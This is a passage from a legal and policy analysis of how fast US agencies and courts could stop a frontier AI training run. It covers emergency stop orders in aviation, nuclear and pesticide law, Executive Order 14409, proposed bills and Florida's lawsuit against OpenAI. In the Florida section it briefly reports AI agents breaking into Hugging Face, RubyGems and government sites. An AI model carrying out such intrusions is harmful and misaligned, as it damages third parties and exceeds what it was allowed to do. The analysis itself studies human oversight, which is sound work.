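| EPA emergency pesticide suspension, 7 U.S.C. 136d(c)(3) | An imminent hazard exists, and the emergency leaves no time for a hearing | EPA Administrator | 5 days to request a hearing, which must normally start within 5 days of the request |

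The aviation power is the loosest. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 46105. Regulations and orders*, the Administrator only has to be "of the opinion" that there is an emergency. They can then act with or without notice and without following the ordinary procedure for agency rules and orders.

Mine inspectors probably have the fastest stop-order power, because the person who finds the danger also issues the order. An inspector who sees an imminent danger decides how much of the mine it affects and orders the operator to withdraw everyone from that area, except a few people the law exempts. This could take minutes. Under the U.S. Code, neither the review commission nor any court may grant temporary relief from the order, so it stays in force until an inspector lifts it or the operator wins the case.

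A reactor owner has a better chance of early relief. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, it can ask the presiding officer, in effect the judge, to cancel an order's immediate effect before the full hearing. The owner must first produce evidence that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. NRC staff then have five days to reply and must persuade the officer that they had adequate evidence. The NRC (2015) clarified by rule what each side must show. The order stays in force in the meantime, and a decision in the owner's favour takes effect only if the commissioners agree.

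To suspend a pesticide, the EPA must make two findings. The first is an "imminent hazard", which means that continued use would probably cause unreasonable harm before the agency could cancel the product's registration. The second is an "emergency", which means that serious harm is likely even before the agency could hold a suspension hearing, which takes much less time than cancellation. The EPA also has to weigh the product's benefits. Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024) describes the resulting burden on the agency as heightened.

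Similarly, the Secretary of Transportation can impose immediate restrictions on railways to deal with a hazard, but must offer a review afterwards, according to the statute's text at FindLaw.

### How long the evidence took

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA at first reaffirmed that the model was safe, even as airlines and regulators in dozens of countries grounded it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

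The FAA reversed itself on 13 March, when new evidence suggested similarities between the two accidents. That day investigators found new information in the wreckage about how the aircraft had been set up just after take-off, and the FAA also had newly refined satellite data on its flight path. *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) reported that President Trump announced the grounding that afternoon. Acting Administrator Daniel Elwell signed the order. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again. An airline that disobeyed could lose its certificate to operate.

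In *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA justified its order by saying that similarities between the crashes warranted further investigation of a possible shared cause. It didn't claim to know what the cause was. That is a low standard of evidence, though 346 people had died by then.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash and 135 days after the Lion Air crash, so its response time depends on which crash counts as the danger signal. The grounding lasted about 20 months. The FAA, rather than a court, rescinded the order on 18 November 2020, and only for aircraft that met new requirements (FAA, 2020).

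The NRC's best-known shutdown took a week. On 24 March 1987 its regional office received a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. An investigator interviewed staff through the weekend. Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations, later credited those interviews with establishing an immediate safety concern. On 31 March he ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. (The other was already down for refuelling.)

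NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reported initial findings that operators had at times been sleeping or inattentive over a period of at least five months. So the agency acted quickly once it had a witness, but the danger had existed for much longer. The plant stayed closed for two years, until the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let it reopen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

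Stello's order, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* quotes, relied on the NRC's lack of "reasonable assurance" that the owner would run the plant safely. He didn't have to show that an accident was about to happen. A regulator can act on a lack of assurance when the company needs a licence to operate.

The EPA took far longer to suspend DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions. In 2013 it told AMVAC, the only manufacturer, to submit more than 20 studies, including one on thyroid development that was due in January 2016. AMVAC submitted that study in August 2022, after the EPA had begun a separate procedure to suspend the product for missing data. The study found hormone changes in rat fetuses at one-tenth of a dose that caused no harmful thyroid effects in their mothers.

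The EPA published its assessment of the risk to workers and their unborn children in May 2023, warned the public in April 2024 and issued the emergency order on 6 August 2024, two years after the study and about 15 months after the assessment. According to the EPA (2024), the order was the first of its type in almost 40 years, and an ordinary cancellation takes several months if the manufacturer accepts it but could take several years if it doesn't.

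The EPA issued the order even though AMVAC had already promised to stop selling DCPA. The agency noted in the Federal Register (2024) that it could not enforce the promise and that growers still held stocks they had bought earlier. An official weighing a developer's voluntary pause would also be unable to enforce it, and any copies of a model that had already left the developer would still be in other people's hands, as the growers' stocks were.

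Each of these orders took effect as soon as the agency chose, so the large differences in speed came from the evidence and the agency's willingness to act on it.

Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes had wreckage to examine, whereas the EPA had to infer the pesticide DCPA's harm to children from an experiment on rats, using data that the manufacturer controlled. A dangerous training run would probably be more like the DCPA case, because the evidence would be test results, the developer would hold most of them, and the harm would not yet have happened.

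### Why the Constitution allows an order before a hearing

The Constitution forbids the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing first. The Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions for urgent dangers if a prompt hearing follows.

*Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's licence for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test after being arrested for drunk driving. The driver could get a hearing on the day he handed in the licence, but not before. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. It weighed the driver's interest in keeping the licence, the risk of a mistaken suspension and the state's interest in safe roads. The risk of a mistake was low because a police officer had seen the refusal.

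*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) concerned a bank president whom federal regulators suspended after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. By statute, he was entitled to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted this timetable but said that a long enough delay would be unconstitutional. It gave weight to the indictment because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause.

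*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), unlike those two cases, involved an industrial operation. The Court upheld a federal power to halt surface mining immediately, partly because the statute defined the danger specifically and offered prompt review.

The same reasoning could justify a halt to AI training. The developer's loss would be large, but a checkpoint would preserve the work, so the loss would be easier to limit than that of a business whose stock is rotting. The government's case would be weakest on the risk of error, because experts may disagree about what an evaluation of a half-trained model means, whereas a refused breath test is a simple fact. An independent tester's assessment could serve roughly the same purpose as the indictment in *Mallen*.

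### What an AI stop order would need

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, is the obvious candidate to run such a regime, but it has no power to compel anyone. Congress would have to give it that power or create another agency. Under the approval regime that Mark and Scher discuss, the regulator could require one approval for a training run and another for release, as the NRC does for building and operating a reactor. To suspend a licence, it could rely on a lack of reasonable assurance, as Stello did, and wouldn't have to prove that disaster was close.

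The trigger for a stop order on AI training is harder to write. The "imminent danger" standard works in a mine, where an inspector can see a failing roof. A model in training may harm nobody until someone uses it or it gains access to outside systems, and by then halting training may come too late to prevent the harm.

Mining law has a second provision, 30 U.S.C. 817(b), that fits better. It covers conditions that are not yet an imminent danger, that existing technology can't fix, and that leave no reasonable assurance that continued mining won't create an imminent danger. This describes a worrying training run fairly well. However, the statute requires an investigation and an opportunity for a public hearing before the government can order a withdrawal on that ground, so this broader power is slower to use.

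Legislators drafting an AI statute would face the same choice. The FAA's formula, which relies on the Administrator's opinion, would let a regulator act quickly and broadly, but it would also give the regulator much more discretion.

A regulator would also need evidence it could obtain without the developer's cooperation. Mine inspectors can enter a mine, and if an operator refuses entry or withholds records, the government can ask a court for an injunction. An AI regulator would need similar powers to see training logs, checkpoints and evaluation results and to interview staff, and it would need them before anything went wrong. Even with a right to demand data, an agency can wait years if it lets the deadline slip. The thyroid study on DCPA arrived more than six years late.

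The deadline for review matters more for AI than for most industries, because a frontier run may last only weeks or months. A process that allows 20 days to demand a hearing and sets no deadline for a decision could use up much of that time. The pesticide statute has a tighter schedule. A manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, which must start within another five unless both sides agree to wait. After the evidence is presented, the presiding officer has ten days to recommend a decision, and the Administrator then has seven days to decide. If presenting the evidence took five days, a developer halted under this schedule would have a decision within 32 days of the order.

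### What Executive Order 14409 does

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce letter. The order created no FDA-style oversight, though some officials had earlier compared what they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Its main provision on frontier models, section 3, gave national security and other officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to designate "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, the officials were also to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

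Section 3(c) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. The disclaimer covers training because it includes "development". It doesn't ban such requirements or stop Congress from creating a licensing power. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have, so the order didn't block the Commerce letter.

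Under the order, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was to issue binding directives within 30 days, but these apply to civilian federal agencies, not to developers.

The framework could still help officials learn of a dangerous capability before training ends, because developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. This would work only if the developer chose to ask and the danger was a cyber one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The framework's 1 August deadline passed without any public confirmation that the framework existed, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

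### Proposals for a standing power

A few days before the Commerce letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in an essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if third-party assessment found that it presented unacceptable risks. This would be a stop power over deployment, so a developer could presumably keep training a model that it was not allowed to release.

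California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to have a shutdown mechanism that could stop training in place before training began. They would also have had to write down the conditions for using it. To force a shutdown, the Attorney General would have had to sue and ask a judge for an injunction, because no state official could have ordered one alone.

The closest thing to a licensing bill in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme, and anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill has not become law, and its central prohibition applies to deployment. H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, is also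 still a proposal and would require developers to evaluate certain models before deploying them.

The most detailed federal text is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft (the stage before a bill) that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026. It would require transparency reports from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, along with independent verification and whistleblower protections. The law firm Spencer Fane lists no provision that would give the government power to halt training. The draft would also override state frontier-safety laws for three years, which could prevent a state from adopting a stop power even if no federal one existed.

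It isn't entirely clear why so few proposals cover training. Consumer and trade law apply more easily to a model's release than to its training, and lawmakers may also doubt that an agency could judge an unfinished model. Another reason may be that governments tend to create stop-order powers after a disaster. Mark and Scher point out that the FAA was a response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon.

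### The risk of political misuse

An official who can stop a company's most important project within hours can also use that power to punish the company. Critics of a standing stop power can cite the government's action against Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans in June to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the action as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. Some features that make stop orders effective would also make such misuse more harmful. Under the mining rule, for example, even a baseless order would remain in force until the case ended.

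Amodei proposed pairing the power with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Older regimes include some tested protections of this kind. The FAA has to state the facts behind an order, and the NRC has to defend its evidence before a presiding officer. An emergency pesticide suspension lapses if the EPA doesn't begin cancellation proceedings within 90 days, so officials can't suspend a product indefinitely without moving to cancel it. In a letter of 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it applies when it restricts a model, which laws it relies on, and how a company can challenge the decision.

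The lack of a standing power didn't protect Anthropic in June, because officials improvised with export law, which offered the company no hearing. A statute with a defined trigger and a review date would probably give a developer more protection than Anthropic had.

This reply works only if the new power replaces the improvised ones. If Congress added a careful stop-order procedure but left export letters available for the same purpose, an official who wanted to avoid the hearing could send a letter instead. Congress could close that gap by making the new procedure the only way to halt a frontier model on safety grounds. Protecting the official who signs the order from political pressure would be harder, because a president who can dismiss the head of an agency can press for or against an order, whatever findings the statute requires.

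Pressure against an order may be the more common problem. The FAA defended the 737 MAX while other countries were grounding it, and the EPA went almost 40 years without issuing an emergency suspension of a pesticide. An AI regulator could easily take months to stop a training run that it had the legal power to stop in an hour, if it depended on developers for its expertise and worked under a president who wanted American companies to stay ahead.

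## How quickly could a court order a developer to stop training?

An official who lacks the power to stop a training run can ask a judge to order it stopped. A judge can sign a temporary restraining order (TRO) on the day the request arrives, so a court could in principle act as fast as the Commerce Department did in June. But Florida asked a state court on 28 September 2026 to restrict OpenAI's development of new models, and 51 days later there was still no sign of a ruling.

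Florida never asked for a same-day order, which partly explains the delay. The larger problem is that a fast procedure doesn't help much without a law that covers training.

### The same-day order

Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge issue a temporary restraining order before the defendant can respond. The government's lawyers would have to file a complaint stating the legal claim, along with a sworn statement of specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the judge can hear the other side. They would also have to certify in writing what they did to notify the developer, or why they shouldn't have to.

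Lawyers usually attach a draft order to their request, which saves time because the judge can edit and sign it. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, won a temporary restraining order against a former engineer in September 2025, the judge signed an edited version of xAI's draft, which is still titled *Proposed Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

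A temporary restraining order binds the developer, its staff and anyone working with them who has actual notice of it. An email can give that notice, so the order could bind the developer within minutes of the judge signing it.

An order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same length of time if there is good cause, and for longer only if the defendant agrees. A developer that objected would therefore face at most 28 days before the government needed a preliminary injunction. The developer could also ask the judge to cancel the order on two days' notice to the government.

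State courts have their own rules, which are often worded similarly. A Vermont court applied its state's version to a man's request to stop software updates that he believed would destroy four "autonomous presences", in a ruling published by the Vermont Judiciary. Florida calls both the short order and the longer one a temporary injunction, and its judges can also issue one without notice.

### How fast courts have bound OpenAI before

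Courts have already issued several quick orders against OpenAI, though none concerned training. On Friday 10 April 2026, a woman asked the San Francisco Superior Court to act against an ex-boyfriend who, she said, had used ChatGPT to harass her. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (Edelson PC, 2026) requested a temporary restraining order, a hearing on a preliminary injunction and early access to OpenAI's evidence. Three days later, on Monday, Judge Harold Kahn held an emergency hearing and ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May (*ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

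If the defendant has had notice, a temporary restraining order (TRO) can last much longer than 14 days. A federal judge's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025) told OpenAI on 21 November 2025 to stop using the name "Cameo" in Sora, its video generator. The judge extended the order by 45 days in December because she wouldn't have a decision ready, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025). She granted a preliminary injunction on 14 February 2026, 85 days after the first order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) describes a TRO from June 2025 that survived an appeal in December and was not replaced by a preliminary injunction until April 2026.

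The orders against OpenAI in the stalking and trademark cases were easy to grant. OpenAI had already suspended the alleged stalker's account, and it could comply with the trademark orders by choosing another name. Trademark law also presumes irreparable harm once the claimant shows that it will probably win. A judge would hesitate much longer before ordering a developer to stop training, because that order would leave a data center's AI chips idle.

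*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is a closer precedent. The federal government wanted to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge in Wisconsin issued a TRO on 9 March 1979, after hearing both sides, and a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The government had a strong statute in the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted the information and let the Attorney General seek an injunction against anyone "about to" violate it.

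Judges generally dislike acting before they have heard from the defendant, even when time is short. In October 2026, weeks before an election, the Republican Party of Florida asked a court in Highlands County, where Florida's case against OpenAI is pending, to block a Democratic advertisement. The judge refused to block it without hearing the other side and told the party to serve the defendants and arrange a hearing, according to WLRN's *Florida GOP sues to block Democratic ad, but judge declines immediate ban* (2026). Political speech gets unusually strong protection, so the refusal is only a rough guide to how a judge would treat an AI developer.

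### A law the developer is breaking

An official who asks a judge to halt training needs a legal claim, not just evidence that the training is dangerous. The claim must be that the developer is violating or is about to violate a statute, or that the training is a common-law wrong such as public nuisance.

Congress has sometimes made danger itself grounds for a lawsuit. Under section 7003 of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the federal waste law, the EPA can sue when it has evidence that a company's handling of waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. It doesn't have to show that the company broke any other rule. The court can then order the company to stop, clean up, or both. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), which concerned the same phrase in a neighbouring section, the Supreme Court explained that the threat must exist now,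 though its effects may come later.

A law of this kind would suit a dangerous training run quite well, because an official could sue over a model that already showed alarming abilities, even if nobody would be hurt until the developer finished and released it.

The frontier AI laws of California and New York offer nothing similar, only fines. More general state laws may fill part of the gap. New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated illegal acts in business, and California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against business practices that violate other laws. No court seems to have tested either law against a frontier developer. Both require a violation, such as a failure to follow a published safety framework, so officials could not use them against a developer that followed every rule and then found its half-trained model to be dangerous.

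The official also needs to get evidence from the developer quickly. Early access to documents, which the San Francisco claimant requested along with her temporary restraining order, could help. But a judge must already be fairly worried to order it, and a developer would need at least a few days to hand over training logs that outsiders could understand.

### Florida v. OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The suit followed prosecutors' review of chats between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

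The 83-page complaint has ten counts, all under Florida law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as a 'public nuisance'*. They rest on three main legal theories:

- **Consumer protection.** The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act forbids deceptive, unfair or unconscionable conduct in trade. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while hiding its risks, and that it collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.
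- **Negligence, product liability and fraud.** Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly, sold a defective product, failed to warn users and misrepresented its safety. Among other things, it says that OpenAI compressed the safety evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week to beat a Google launch.
- **Public nuisance.** This is the old common-law wrong of interfering unreasonably with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. A court can order the person responsible to end the nuisance.

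In June, Florida asked for changes to ChatGPT. It wanted a permanent injunction on collecting young children's data, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a finding that distributing ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, summarizes the requested relief similarly. The request to stop new models seems to have come only in September, after the Hugging Face attack.

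| Stage in 2026 | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint until OpenAI moved the case to federal court | 1 June to 2 July | 31 |
| Federal court until the reported return to state court | 2 July to 10 September | 70 |
| Reported return until the motion for a temporary injunction | 10 to 28 September | 18 |
| Motion until the latest known status, still undecided | 28 September to 18 November | 51 |

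By 18 November the case was 170 days old. The attack on Hugging Face, probably the strongest danger signal in Florida's motion, had begun 130 days before that date. If a court ever grants the request, the time to bind will therefore be at least 130 days.

### How removal cost 70 days

A defendant can move some cases from state to federal court, which lawyers call removal. This is an effective way to delay a case because it doesn't need a judge's permission. Once the defendant files a notice, the state court must stop work on the case unless a federal judge sends it back.

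To move a state's lawsuit to federal court, the defendant needs a federal question. A state doesn't count as a citizen of itself, so a company can't remove the case just because it is based elsewhere. OpenAI relied on one count that refers to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law. It argued that this count actually arose under federal law and that state attorneys general can enforce COPPA only in federal court.

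Florida had tried to keep the case in state court by disclaiming any federal claim in paragraph 30 of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) and saying it cited federal statutes only to show public policy and standards. On 10 July, Florida asked federal judge Aileen Cannon to return the case to state court and make OpenAI pay the state's legal costs, as WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay the case, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

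Both sides had filed their arguments by 31 July, and the press reported on 10 September that the judge had sent the case back to state court. She found that her court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rested on a violation of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Federal law bars appeals from most decisions of this type, so her ruling ended the federal proceedings.

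If OpenAI had won, the case might have moved again, this time to California, where OpenAI is located. In Florida's separate suit against Meta, a federal judge held that COPPA cases generally belong where the defendant is located, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*.

OpenAI's brief cited three similar cases, against Meta, TikTok and Discord, in which federal judges had sent state lawsuits back to state court. OpenAI used them to argue that moving its case to federal court was reasonable enough that it should not have to pay Florida's costs. A developer can therefore expect to lose this dispute and still gain about ten weeks, which is a large part of a training run.

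In a real emergency, removal would probably delay an order by less than 70 days. Florida hadn't yet filed a motion for interim relief, so the federal judge didn't have to rule quickly. A state could ask the federal court for a TRO while the two sides argued about jurisdiction. It would do better to get the order from the state court on the first day, before the developer could remove the case. Such an order stays in force after removal until it expires or the federal judge changes it.

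Removal can also put the request before a less sympathetic judge. In August 2025 a federal court refused Florida an injunction against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in a suit to enforce a state law limiting teenagers' access to social media. Florida appealed and argued that the case belonged in state court (Minsky, 2025, *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court*). In October 2026 the state won a ruling that allowed its social-media ban for minors, according to the Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. If this was the same law, as seems likely, Florida spent more than a year in court even with a statute written for the purpose, and it has only general law to use against OpenAI.

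### The September motion

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for six orders that would last while the case proceeded. The first would bar OpenAI from developing any AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The other five would keep ChatGPT away from minors in Florida, limit the collection of young children's data, and stop OpenAI from overstating ChatGPT's safety, presenting it as human, or letting it prolong conversations to hold users' attention.

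Most of the evidence for the first order comes from OpenAI's own incidents. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida cites the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, an attack on RubyGems (a service for programmers) and attempts to hack US government websites. Florida also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

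Uthmeier's lawyers also cited Altman's statement that the industry should slow down. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the lawyers wrote, presenting the injunction as something OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied publicly that the company had announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, three days before the motion, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. He also said OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

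OpenAI's legal defence will probably resemble its arguments in three private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. In those cases, it has told a federal court that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has answered that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

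Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, still listed the motion as "under deliberation" on 18 November. The database may lag behind the court's docket, but the late-October Hindustan Times article also mentioned no ruling.

### Whether Florida's theories reach training

Florida's request is stronger than it may look. The state's consumer law lets a court forbid the deception and also impose reasonable restrictions on the defendant's future activities. Florida may also find it easier than a private claimant would to establish irreparable harm. In *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), a Florida appeals court wrote that judges presume such harm when the government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, its general authority to protect health and safety. OpenAI, which says it has already stopped the work, would struggle to claim a large loss from an order to stop it.

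But the state still has to show that it will probably win on the merits, and the evidence doesn't fit the legal theories very well. The consumer-protection claim is about what OpenAI tells Floridians and sells them. The natural remedy for lying about a product is to stop the lie or the sale. It is hard to describe training a model that nobody in Florida has used yet as deceptive trade.

Public nuisance law fits better because it focuses on danger and doesn't require a sale. In August 2026, New Mexico used it to obtain a $567 million order requiring Meta to repair a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million jury penalty. But the order came more than two and a half years after the state sued, and the harm to children had already happened.

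Florida's courts have been more cautious. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County asked a court to declare gun makers' business methods a nuisance and order them to redesign their weapons. The appeals court refused, calling the suit an attempt to regulate firearms through the judiciary. OpenAI can make the same objection if a judge is asked to supervise AI development. Florida can reply that gun makers had no control over the people who fired the guns, whereas OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face. That difference is real, but Hugging Face isn't a Florida consumer, and Australia's Medicare portal has even less connection to Highlands County.

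The pause weakens Florida's case for urgency. A defendant can't usually end a lawsuit by stopping the conduct temporarily, because it could start again once the judge dismissed the case. But a temporary injunction requires a more immediate threat, and OpenAI can say that no dangerous run is under way. Florida's best answer is that OpenAI alone decides when to resume.

The judge would also have to write an order clear enough to follow, because the court may later have to punish violations. "Independent third-party guardrails and approval" doesn't specify who would approve a model, by what standard or how quickly. It's also unclear whether "developing" includes testing a finished model or making small adjustments to an old one. An order that paused training runs above a stated computing threshold until a named evaluator had reported would be easier to enforce, but the judge would be doing the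 work of a regulator.

A judge persuaded by Florida's case would probably grant the orders about children and marketing, which follow directly from the complaint, but refuse or postpone the one about new models.

### Could a Florida judge stop training in Texas?

An injunction binds a person or company, so a court with authority over a defendant can order it to stop doing something outside the court's territory. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952). A Florida judge could therefore, in theory, order OpenAI to halt a training run in a Texas data centre.

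First, the judge may not have enough authority over OpenAI. According to the complaint, all five OpenAI entities were formed in Delaware and have their main offices in San Francisco. A Florida court can therefore hear only claims connected with what OpenAI does in Florida. The complaint cites millions of ChatGPT users in the state, including thousands in Highlands County. That is probably enough for claims about ChatGPT, but it is a much weaker basis for controlling an unreleased model being trained elsewhere. Altman, who lives in California, has separately reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him personally.

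The Constitution also limits how far one state can govern conduct in another, but states have considerable freedom to set conditions on what companies sell within their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. By analogy, Florida could more safely bar OpenAI from releasing a model in Florida unless an independent body had approved how the company trained it. OpenAI could then keep training, even if that meant losing its Florida customers.

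In June, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida". In WLRN's list of the state's September requests, the orders about minors have the same limit, but the order about new models does not. If the judge added the limit, the order would not affect a training run in another state, but leaving it out would give OpenAI a strong ground for appeal.

A temporary injunction would also be awkward to enforce. The judge could fine OpenAI for contempt and collect from its Florida revenue, which is millions of dollars a year, according to the complaint. A company of OpenAI's size may lose less money by paying the fines than by halting a run. Courts in other states must respect Florida's final judgments, but a temporary injunction isn't final, so a California or Texas court wouldn't have to enforce it.

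Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts, over the marketing and design of ChatGPT (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Each suit gives another judge a chance to act, but most states would face the same doubts about their reach.

California's courts have full authority over companies based in the state, and the San Francisco court took only three days to issue its order in April. The state's Attorney General would still need a legal claim that the training itself was unlawful.

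## How quickly could an agency issue an emergency rule without public comment?

A court order binds only the developers in the lawsuit, whereas an agency rule can bind the whole industry at once.

An agency could probably issue an emergency rule without public comment about two months after deciding to act, or within days if it had the evidence and the text ready. Any federal agency can skip public comment in a real emergency. But doing so doesn't give the agency power over a new subject, and no agency currently seems to have power over AI training.

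### Why an ordinary rule takes most of a year

A rule that halted frontier training would almost certainly be a "major" rule, a category that includes any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs normally reviews such a rule both as a proposal and in its final form.

The table combines the review and comment periods from Mark and Scher with the waiting periods from *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

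| Stage | Usual length | Emergency shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| White House review of the proposal | Up to 90 days | The agency publishes no proposal |
| Public comment | 30 to 60 days, or as many as 180 for a complex rule | Good cause under 5 U.S.C. 553(b)(B) |
| White House review of the final rule | Up to 90 days | Faster review |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | Good cause under 5 U.S.C. 553(d)(3) and, for a major rule, 808(2) |

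A major rule would take 300 days with a 60-day comment period and every other stage at its maximum, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. The White House may finish its reviews early, but the drafting could easily use up the time saved.

A rule that also required developers to report regularly to the government could need separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say approval can take up to 208 days. A simple order to stop wouldn't need it, but the reports officials would use to check compliance might.

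### Skipping the comments and the wait

An agency that claims good cause must include its finding and a brief statement of reasons in the rule. It needs good cause both to skip the comment period and to drop the 30-day wait before the rule takes effect. Agencies usually give the same reasons for both, though some courts apply a looser test for dropping the wait. Those courts ask only whether the urgency outweighs the affected companies' need for time to prepare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025).

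Dropping the 30-day wait without justification also has milder consequences than wrongly skipping the comment period, which usually loses the agency the whole rule. Two appeals courts have held that a rule issued without the required wait has no effect for the first 30 days and applies in full after that.

Emergency rules are fairly rare among major rules. GAO counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, and agencies issued 128 of them without a prior proposal. Of those, 116 were interim final rules, which take effect before the agency collects public comments, and agencies relied on good cause for 82 of the 116. The pandemic accounted for 55 of the 128. Agencies issued between two and ten in each non-pandemic year. GAO did not assess whether the agencies' reasons were good enough.

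Interim rules can also stay in effect for a long time. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis that found agencies never finalized 69% of the interim rules from the Obama administration and 82% of those from the first Trump administration. An interim halt on training could therefore remain in force for years unless the agency, Congress or a court ended it.

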